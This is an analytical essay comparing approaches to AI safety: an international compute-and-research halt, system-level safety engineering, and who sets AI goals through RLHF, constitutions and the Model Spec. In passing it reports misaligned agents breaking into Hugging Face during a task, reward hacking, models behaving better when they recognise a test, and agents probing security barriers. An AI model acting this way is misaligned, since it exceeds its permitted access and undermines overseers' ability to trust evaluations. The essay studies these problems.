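Verification relies on frontier training needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether they were training new models or only running old ones.

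An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes secret training in a garage unattractive. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year. After four more years at that rate, a model with the same capability would need 1/81 of the computation, and the 16 chips could train it in under three weeks.

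This is why the draft also bans some research, a measure its authors say they dislike. The ban would cover work that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. Inspectors would interview researchers, which is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The coalition would first use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against countries that broke the rules or did not join, and could then disrupt a project in other ways.

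The restrictions MIRI proposes would last until, for example, alignment researchers had built up years of success and experts agreed that their methods worked. Similarly, a statement from October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it was safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the statement has more than 50,000 signatories.

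### Objections to a halt

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The draft treaty addresses the first reason because it would bind China too. The authors agree that a halt by cautious countries alone would fail, and estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also admit that their plan would forgo some benefits and give up the American lead. The dispute over benefits is partly about how much narrow systems can provide. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in 5–10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If narrow systems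 couldn't do the same work, a halt lasting decades would lead to deaths that more general AI could have prevented.

Tracking chips and interviewing researchers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider the present course worse, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence with hardly any public oversight.

Feasibility is the weakest part of the case for a halt, and the draft says that the political will doesn't exist. It proposes starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency and confidence-building between governments. But delay is a particular problem for this plan, which was to stop before anyone had trained systems that could substantially automate AI research. Once such systems exist, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Amodei reports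 that such automation is already starting across the industry, so a treaty signed now would probably need the more invasive controls that the plan was meant to avoid.

### Would rivals gain, and what is the time for?

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment, but he says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If American companies slowed down and Chinese developers carried on at full speed, the delay could use up the whole lead.

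Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, answer that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI systems take over research, extra chips work like extra researchers, so a country with far more chips could make up for a delay. Parrack considers ways this could fail, including a breakdown of export controls or China pooling its chips when American companies can't. These answers make a short delay look acceptable, but they are less convincing for a delay of many years, which Lifland thinks is necessary. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate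 a deal with China, resuming slowly if China refused.

One company could also stop by itself and see who follows. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but argued in the autumn of 2026 against focusing on unilateral ones. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional version in which the company halts capabilities work, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody else joins. The company would risk months of its lead but might not lose it permanently. Irving concedes that the evidence on whether others were responding would be ambiguous, and that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence.

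In 2023, Amodei asked what to do with the time gained by slowing down. He would use it for alignment research, outside checks and public debate. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to negotiate a longer-lasting agreement.

Time may matter less than where companies put their computing power, according to an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). In the model, a developer divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. If full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts the risk to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers either figure by no more than one percentage point, under the model's baseline limit on how much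 service customers lose. This weakens the case for slowing down mainly to give researchers more time, though a 51% chance of catastrophe does not support developing at full speed. The result depends on safety research turning extra computing power into useful knowledge at the rate Gan assumes, and MIRI doubts that today's field could do so.

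## The view that safety belongs to the whole system and not to the model

An office agent that pays invoices may do little harm in a firm where a clerk approves every payment, but a great deal in one where nobody checks. On the third view, it makes little sense to ask whether the agent is safe without knowing where it will run, what it can access and who can stop it. Better training can still help, but people who hold this view expect more from changes to the software, staff and rules around the model. The idea comes from safety engineering, which has long dealt with aircraft and spacecraft.

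### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers traditionally looked for parts that might fail and often added backups. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks this approach misses a growing share of accidents. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she proposed an alternative called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that whoever or whatever was supposed to keep a process within safe limits didn't.

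The controller can be a part, a person or an institution. Lecture slides from MIT describe a space shuttle seal that did not control the release of hot gas, and a public health system that did not control the contamination of milk with melamine, an industrial chemical. The trade magazine Control quotes Leveson as calling safety "an emergent property", which arises from how components interact.

The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson wrote with John Thomas, turns her accident model into a procedure. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. For every command, they ask what happens if it isn't given, is given when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong moment, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might make these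 mistakes, including ones that don't involve anything breaking.

*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed while landing in Warsaw in 1993. Thrust reversers help a plane stop by directing engine thrust forwards. They are dangerous in the air, so the A320's software kept them locked until it detected evidence of a landing: a weight of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The pilots could not override the software.

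The pilots expected a crosswind, so they came in tilted and touched down on one side first. The runway was wet, and the wheels slid instead of spinning up. The plane was therefore still flying by the software's definition. The software did not release the reversers until nine seconds after touchdown, and at 150 knots a plane covers about 700 metres in that time. The A320 ran off the end of the runway and caught fire.

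The sensors, the software and the reversers all worked as specified. A spare copy of the software would have produced the same result, and testers who checked the program against its specification would have passed it. The mistake was in what the specification assumed about landings, and in a design that gave the people who knew better no way to act.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied Leveson's work to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Dobbe argues that designers can't make an AI system safe through choices about the model alone. A safety analysis also has to include how people use the system, whom it affects, and the formal and informal institutions around it.

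The office agent could have a similar accident. Suppose a firm's ordering software approves small quotes from known suppliers, the agent pays any invoice that matches an approved order, and a clerk checks the payments the agent flags. A thief takes over a supplier's mailbox, then sends a quote and an invoice with a new bank account. The invoice matches the approved order, so the agent pays it. A better agent might have noticed the new account, but the firm could also have prevented the loss by having someone phone the supplier. An analyst using Leveson's method would find that nobody had the job of checking changed bank details.

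Other safety engineers have reached similar conclusions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention is shifting from the safe use of AI to safe AI, and think it should shift the other way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to loss of control, the outcome that worries alignment researchers most, so the system view isn't limited to routine tasks like invoicing.

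### Why a model can't recognise a phishing email

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view of AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click a link. The harm is in the web page, which the model isn't given when it writes the email, so it could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

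A perfectly obedient model would therefore still help a criminal, who doesn't need to trick it into breaking its rules. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences, such as email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses, where attackers use the output. They also think misuse is easier to detect afterwards, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to judge each request as it comes.

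Their claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They accept that models should refuse to produce some content, such as child sexual abuse material, whatever the context, and they don't regard alignment work as useless.

The phishing argument has also weakened since 2024. A chatbot saw one request, but an agent may set up the web page, write the email and collect the passwords, which gives it plenty of evidence of their purpose. Criminals can avoid this by dividing the work between several agents, so the argument still partly holds.

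### Why Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor widened the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it is like earlier general-purpose technologies, which changed society a great deal but only as fast as people and organisations could adapt. They favour resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk, meaning that society should be able to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

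They have since moved further in this direction. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation and described alignment as "only one part" of a broad set of defences. They consider resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, the safety of a city's water supply can't depend on every developer in the world having trained its models well.

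Across their essays, they ask different institutions to do different things:

- Lawmakers should make it clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.
- Companies should meet standards for how they govern themselves, so that known safety tools get used.
- Anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should monitor misuse and report it.
- Outside testers should lead red-teaming and give early warning of what attackers can now do. A developer has little reason to build the best possible hacking tool out of its own model, because it would then have to admit that it was selling something dangerous.
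- Governments and defenders should prepare for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe a split over the incidents of summer 2026. AI safety researchers mostly saw a crisis for alignment, while security practitioners mostly saw companies neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan side more with the security practitioners. AI control means restricting and monitoring agents so that even misaligned ones can't do serious harm, and they think known control methods would have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment, though they don't think control is a solved problem.

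They also acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The last mistake is the most awkward for their view, which depends on the organisations around a model doing their jobs. They propose strengthening those organisations through liability and governance standards. That may be right, but the evidence that controls would have worked also shows that a leading company didn't use them.

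### Is alignment a technological fix?

The debate about when engineering can substitute for social change is much older. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) credits Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with coining "technological fix" in 1965. A year later, in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that social problems are hard to solve because many people have to change their behaviour. A technological fix doesn't require them to. For instance, a safer car protects a drunk driver who would have ignored a campaign for sobriety.

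Christiano's argument for a low alignment tax has the same structure, since it doesn't require careless companies to become careful.

Weinberg was enthusiastic about technological fixes, sometimes too much so. He had little doubt that huge nuclear desalination plants would line many dry coasts within twenty years, but they never did. He admitted, though, that fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. His example was the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with a "terribly fragile" peace. He concluded that technology would never replace social engineering but would give it more time to work. Under Amodei's plan for pacing, society would instead give engineers more time.

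In 2008, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules in *Nature* for identifying problems that suit a technological fix. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes how they mainly contrast vaccination, which has made great progress, with the teaching of reading, which has no comparably effective method.

Their first rule is that the technology must largely contain the link between the problem and its solution. A vaccine meets this rule, so it works even in a badly run health system. Alignment meets it for one important problem. If a model pursues goals that nobody gave it, the fault is in the model, and a repair stays with the model wherever it is used. But alignment does nothing about the phisher, the landing software or a competitor who declines to make the repair.

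The second rule is that people must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Pielke's example, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, is polio, which fell from almost 58,000 American cases a year in the early 1950s to none in 2000. Alignment researchers have a few measures like this, such as how often a coding model looks up the answer. But a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and a year without an AI takeover looks the same whether the models are aligned or just too weak to attempt one.

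Researchers often don't say what they are trying to achieve either. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, searched 37,260 abstracts in a large archive of language-processing research and narrowed them to 281 papers on sociotechnical alignment, which concerns whether AI behaviour is socially desirable. Annotators then labelled each paper's alignment target. The label they used most often was "underspecified", for abstracts that didn't clearly state one.

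The other papers had targets as different as safety, cultural fit and humour. Many mentioned "values" without saying whose, or took safety standards from existing datasets without checking whether they suited the people concerned. The review covers only one research community and its labels come from abstracts, so some papers may have been clearer in the full text. Even so, two researchers could both report better alignment but have measured unrelated things. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, add that a system aligned in one context may not be aligned in another, so researchers also need to say where their results apply.

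The third rule is that research helps most when it improves an existing standard technique. Alignment has one for today's assistants, because developers can keep improving how they train models on human ratings and automatic checks. Alignment meets this rule less well for superintelligence, which Christiano thinks no current approach can reliably control. The standard technique may also contribute to the problem, since reinforcement learning seems to encourage reward hacking.

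So alignment meets the first rule for some problems, does badly on the second, and meets the third only for fairly ordinary systems. Sarewitz and Nelson advise describing research that doesn't meet the rules as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure. Describing alignment that way is quite different from treating it as the main plan for the next three years.

However, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz show in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the battery with no body of theory and no standard technique to build on. Almudi and colleagues prefer to use the rules for screening. Experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula combines the scores so that a zero on any rule gives zero overall.

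One formula that meets their conditions is to take the lowest score. With invented alignment scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, the result would be 0.2, and only progress on the second rule would raise it. On this reading, the next dollar is best spent finding better ways to tell whether a model is aligned.

The three rules give at least as much reason to doubt reform of AI companies as to doubt alignment. Some safeguards outside the model, such as email scanners, do well on all three, because they block the harmful message, people can count what gets through, and engineers have been improving them for decades. But company governance and broad social resilience look more like the teaching of reading. Sarewitz and Nelson warn that improvement becomes much harder when knowledge has to work through training, incentives, organisations or public policy.

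### When the model can outwit its surroundings

Some critics object only to how absolute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding which belong where takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor already concede much of this in the exceptions they make.

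A commenter on the forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* makes a similar point using the example of a metal rod for a car. A rod that meets a safety standard would be just as strong if nobody had written the standard, although it would be foolish to use it without one. In the same way, a model may have a tendency to deceive people before anyone decides where to use it, though how much damage the tendency does will depend on the system.

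The more serious objection is that a capable, badly aligned model may defeat the system. The software engineer Jeffrey Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, imagines a system that can only answer "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Such a system can't do much harm, however clever the model inside is, but it also has few uses. An office agent has to write emails, run programs and move money, and every new permission gives a misaligned agent another way around the controls. In Carlsmith's terms, tight restrictions handle the problem without solving it.

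A misaligned agent may actively look for gaps in its controls, whereas the landing software at Warsaw wasn't trying to keep the reversers locked. Safety engineers do have experience with opponents who look for gaps. Suppliers in the milk scandal added melamine because it made watered-down milk pass a protein test, which is much like reward hacking. Inspectors could respond by testing for melamine, but they would have had a harder time if the suppliers had been better chemists than they were and could quickly invent new additives.

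To explain why alignment isn't sufficient, Krueger imagined everybody waking up a thousand times smarter. He argued that existing rules and norms would probably not be enough, since people leave many flaws in them alone only because they aren't able to exploit them. The example counts at least as strongly against relying on institutions to contain misaligned systems.

Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident, because misalignment led the agents to break in and weak controls allowed it. OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it has since understood that models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" drove the intrusion. Kapoor and Narayanan can accept this and still argue that known controls would have stopped those agents. It remains an open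 question whether controls will still work on much more capable agents, and whether several layers of them would fail together.

Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies and governments invest in it. They point out that the public learned about the rogue agents of 2026 while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. If AI continues to improve gradually, people should get more warnings like this. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that the framework might stop applying after a sudden break from gradual progress, for example through recursive self-improvement. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* takes the possibility of superintelligence much more seriously and therefore calls technical progress on alignment urgent.

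Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that such a break isn't imminent. They distinguish tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI has advanced rapidly, from open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research in the summer of 2026, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But this is more reassuring about self-improvement than about control, because an agent trying to get past a security barrier can easily check whether it has succeeded. Breaking out is therefore among the tasks on which AI is improving fastest.

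## The view that alignment depends on who sets the goals

An office agent that stays within its controls still has to write to suppliers about late payments. The firm that owns it may want the letters to reveal as little as possible, while the suppliers want to know whether the firm is running out of money. No training method can satisfy both. On the fourth view, alignment therefore depends on who decides what the system should do. Better engineering makes that decision more important, because the system will carry it out more faithfully.

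The usual starting point is a distinction by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into a technical part, how to encode values so that AI systems reliably act on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can finish the technical part first because their method will accept whatever values people eventually choose.

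A training method may suit some values better than others. Reinforcement learning teaches an agent to maximise total reward, which resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the most happiness. Rights, however, rule out some acts even when those acts would raise the total. An agent rewarded for suppliers' average satisfaction might pay one small firm late in order to pay ten others early. If every supplier has a right to payment on the due date, the agent mustn't do this, however much the average improves. Language models have weakened Gabriel's point since 2020 because they can read a rule about rights and discuss how it applies. But a model that can explain a rule may still break it when doing so increases its reward.

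Engineers can't avoid the normative part of alignment by having a system learn values from people's behaviour, because somebody still has to decide whose behaviour it learns from and whether to leave out people who behave badly.

How much it matters who sets the goals depends on what alignment is meant to achieve. Gabriel's minimalist version means tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, while the maximalist version means finding the best scheme for a whole society or the world. Customers and suppliers disagree about letters, but hardly any of them want AI systems to take over. So the fourth view adds little to the case against a takeover and much more to arguments about AI that people control.

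### Is there more to it than choosing values and encoding them?

Gabriel thought that choosing values and encoding them influence each other. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that even together they leave out most of the problem. LaCroix draws on economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Delegation can go wrong because the agent has the wrong objective, because the principal can't see what the agent is doing, or because several principals want different things. Choosing values and encoding them both concern the objective, so doing both perfectly would still leave the other two problems unsolved.

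LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will happen. Police departments want less crime, but nobody can measure future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which partly reflect where officers patrolled. The software sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The software affects the residents of these neighbourhoods most, but they have the least power to correct it.

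LaCroix expects such conflicts to grow as models become more general and reach more people. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it has a narrow task and few people have competing interests in the result, neither of which is true of a general assistant. Yet most technical discussion assumes one person with one agent, as Gabriel and Ghazavi observe in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021).

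LaCroix goes too far in attributing the lack of information to organisations and their incentives. Secrecy explains why a supplier can't read the developer's training instructions, but not why the developer's own engineers can't tell from a model's weights what it will do.

### How raters' disagreements become a reward

Social choices enter the algorithm itself when developers train a model on human feedback, starting with the instructions they write for raters. In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, Sarkar and Faik (2026) distinguish prescriptive methods, in which raters apply a narrow set of principles, from descriptive ones, which leave more to personal judgment. Prescriptive instructions might tell raters to prefer whichever letter reveals less about the customer, which would decide the matter against the suppliers before anyone rated a letter.

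Next, the developer chooses the raters. Sarkar and Faik list some of the decisions involved, including the raters' backgrounds, expertise and pay, how to resolve disagreements, and whether AI should do some of the rating. People who have run a small business may imagine receiving the letter, while office managers may imagine sending it.

Suppose 100 raters compare two letters. Letter a says only when the payment will arrive, and letter b also admits that the customer is short of cash. Seventy raters prefer a and thirty prefer b.

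The developer now fits a reward model, a separate model that gives every answer a score, r. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1+e^−(r(a)−r(b)))

If the two letters have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. For this pair, the left-hand side must be 0.7, so e^(r(a)−r(b)) = 0.7/0.3 and the gap in reward is ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

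Finally, the developer trains the agent to produce answers with high scores. An agent that only maximises reward will send letter a every time. A 51–49 split would produce a gap of only 0.04, but the agent would still send letter a every time.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If the penalty has strength β, the best strategy is to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescale the results to add up to one. If the original model was equally likely to write either letter, the agent sends letter a 70% of the time with β = 1 and 84% of the time with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, it sends letter b about once in 4,800 letters. Engineers normally choose β to stop the agent from exploiting mistakes in the reward model, but their choice also determines how often the agent gives the minority's answer.

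Matching the 70–30 split isn't obviously fairer. If users' preferences split the same way as the raters', an agent that picks letters at random in those proportions will satisfy a user 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always sends letter a will satisfy 70% of users. An agent that learned each user's preference could satisfy nearly all of them. That is a good solution for private matters such as the tone of a diary reminder, but the letter also affects the supplier.

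The formula also can't distinguish disagreement from error, because it treats each answer as having one score, which raters perceive with some noise. A hundred people who each waver between the letters can produce the same 0.85 as two camps that will never agree. LaCroix objects that this kind of training mostly aligns models with average preferences and smooths over legitimate differences. It can matter a great deal who is in the minority. Over ten questions, the same thirty people could lose every time, or the minority could change so that everyone loses about three times.

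Quality control can make this worse. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing too often with the others might turn a 70–30 split into 90–10, which raises the gap to 2.2. LaCroix describes an alternative called "jury learning", which models several raters separately instead of averaging their judgments. This keeps the disagreement visible, but somebody has to choose which raters are on the jury.

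### Who writes the principles?

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model uses written principles to compare answers, replacing many of the comparisons human raters would have made. Much of the raters' influence therefore passes to the people who write the principles.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it a crucial part of training. *Claude’s Constitution* (Anthropic) describes it as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and says all other guidance and training should be consistent with the document. People inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) speaks as a contributor, but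 not on the company's behalf.

Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work, according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The survey may help Anthropic design a better product, but it doesn't give users a vote on the principles, and it left out people who deal with Claude only through someone else's agent. Anthropic has waived its copyright in the constitution, so anyone may amend the text and train another model on it, but only Anthropic can change the version it uses for Claude.

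OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Outsiders can submit feedback, and OpenAI credits them with many changes. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* also mentions a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. But the public has no formal role in approving the text.

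The Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions take priority over those of developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions over users'. Some of OpenAI's rules are absolute, while others are defaults that developers or users can override. A user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, for instance, should get one without a lecture. OpenAI argues that if models obeyed only instructions the company considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Leaving most choices to users reduces OpenAI's influence but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI still decides which choices to leave to them.

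OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the guidance on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. Faithfulness is the foundation and means understanding what people want as well as what they literally ask for. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance.

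Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the reorganised version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one, and notes that the Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level of authority. However, users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling and communicating an action's side effects, which used to be a requirement at that level. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little practical difference.

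For the office agent's suppliers, the agent's side effects are what matter. Suppliers aren't in the chain of command, so they can't instruct the agent. They have some protection, because Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes "care" as including attention to the circumstances of people a model's work affects. OpenAI decides how much weight that carries against the customer's wishes.

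Even a perfectly chosen text works only if models follow it. OpenAI tested its models on scenarios covering the Spec and found that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, then was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the public wrote the whole Spec, models with these compliance rates would still depart from it in more than a tenth of the test cases. So giving the public more control over the principles also requires technical progress.

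### Four proposals for widening the choice

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract with gaps, because nobody can write down everything they want. They discuss a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, which knocks over a vase on the way because its reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker's contract wouldn't mention them either, but the worker would walk around the vase because law, custom and shared expectations supply terms that the employer never wrote.

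Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in the same way, by drawing on the norms and institutions around it. The office agent would then depend less on its owner's instructions. A firm shouldn't have to tell it not to forge a bank letter, just as it needn't tell a new clerk. The proposal works best where the norms are clear. It is less helpful for the supplier letters, since businesses differ over how much a late payer should disclose.

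Another proposal is to ask the public to write the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with about 1,000 American adults, recruited to be representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how an AI system should behave and added 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

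The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half, with the public's putting more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the models trained on them did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and that people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. So public input didn't noticeably reduce performance, at least in this fairly small model.

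The trial is less informative about how to settle real disputes. Voters fell into two groups, and the researchers kept only statements that both groups supported. This excluded one statement that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare and another that gave priority to marginalised communities. Leaving both out may be better than letting 70% of people overrule the other 30%, but the model still has to answer questions where liberty and welfare conflict. Its behaviour then depends on its other training, which the public didn't choose. The researchers also had to merge similar statements and reword them for training, and 1,000 Americans can't represent users elsewhere.

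In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to obey a broad set of laws that governments have already written, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, even when their owners order them not to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their owners but have no respect for the law. A human employee may refuse to commit fraud out of conscience or fear of prison, but a perfectly obedient agent has neither. O'Keefe and colleagues would go further than statutes that bind only developers by imposing legal duties on the agents themselves, without necessarily giving them rights.

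Laws have an advantage over company principles because legislatures and courts already have ways to make, interpret and change them. But the law permits much that people object to, including many evasive letters. It also varies between countries, and an unjust government could use obedient agents to enforce unjust laws.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that aligning AI systems alone isn't enough, since a system may serve its operator perfectly while the operator's goals conflict with everyone else's. It proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions that shape them at the same time. In *Pluralism in AI Governance*, Wa Nkongolo (2026) describes three layers: the AI system, the organisation using it, and the wider society. A regulator following this approach would examine a social media company's business model as well as the algorithm that recommends its videos.

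People need a better record of what they value than clicks or purchases. *Full-Stack Alignment* calls for "thick" models of value, which impose some structure on what counts as a value. One version would include only things that are part of living well, not those that are merely a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. A recommendation system built this way wouldn't count an hour of compulsive scrolling as evidence that someone values scrolling. The paper presents this as a way to limit how people describe their values without imposing a single vision of the good life. But the limit isn't entirely neutral, because some people regard building a fortune as part of living well, and somebody would have to decide whether to accept their answer.

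### Does a fair procedure only move the dispute?

Gabriel doesn't think people need to agree on the true morality before they can align AI. He asks instead whether they could agree on a fair way to choose principles, and suggests three:

- People could look for principles that different cultures already support for their own reasons, such as basic human rights.
- They could ask what everyone would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls in which people don't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and might want it to benefit the worst-off most.
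- They could combine individual views, by adding up preferences or through voting and public debate.

One objection is that people disagree about procedures too. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* raises this problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an argument by Baum and Slavkovik that combining people's preferences can just move the moral choices elsewhere. Before a vote, for example, somebody has to decide who may vote, which options go on the ballot and how to count the votes.

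The rule for combining people's preferences can itself cause problems. Suppose equal thirds of the public rank three principles in the orders A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever principle wins, two-thirds of the public would prefer another. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these votes are equal, so a reward model would score the principles the same way for a sharply divided public as for an indifferent one. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that every rule for combining rankings breaks at least one condition that seems reasonable.

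Gabriel accepts that voting on how to vote raises "the prospect of regress", but he replies that people don't need a perfect rule. They can compare the faults of different procedures in public debate, and a vote can give the result legitimacy because people have actively endorsed it. Democracies have worked this way for a long time without settling the theory of voting.

This answers the logical objection well, partly because refusing to choose a public procedure leaves the decision with whichever departments approve the text at OpenAI or Anthropic. LaCroix's objection to fair procedures is more practical. Agreeing on how to decide doesn't fix a badly chosen proxy or let outsiders see inside a model, and people with more money, expertise or access will have more influence over any procedure.

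The comparison with democracy is weakest on power over the outcome. Unlike voters, who can remove a government that ignores them, participants in a company's consultation can't remove its managers. After the 2023 trial, Anthropic itself chose one principle from the public's constitution, on respect for disability rights, to add to the constitution for Claude 3.

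## Do separate safeguards fail separately? The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

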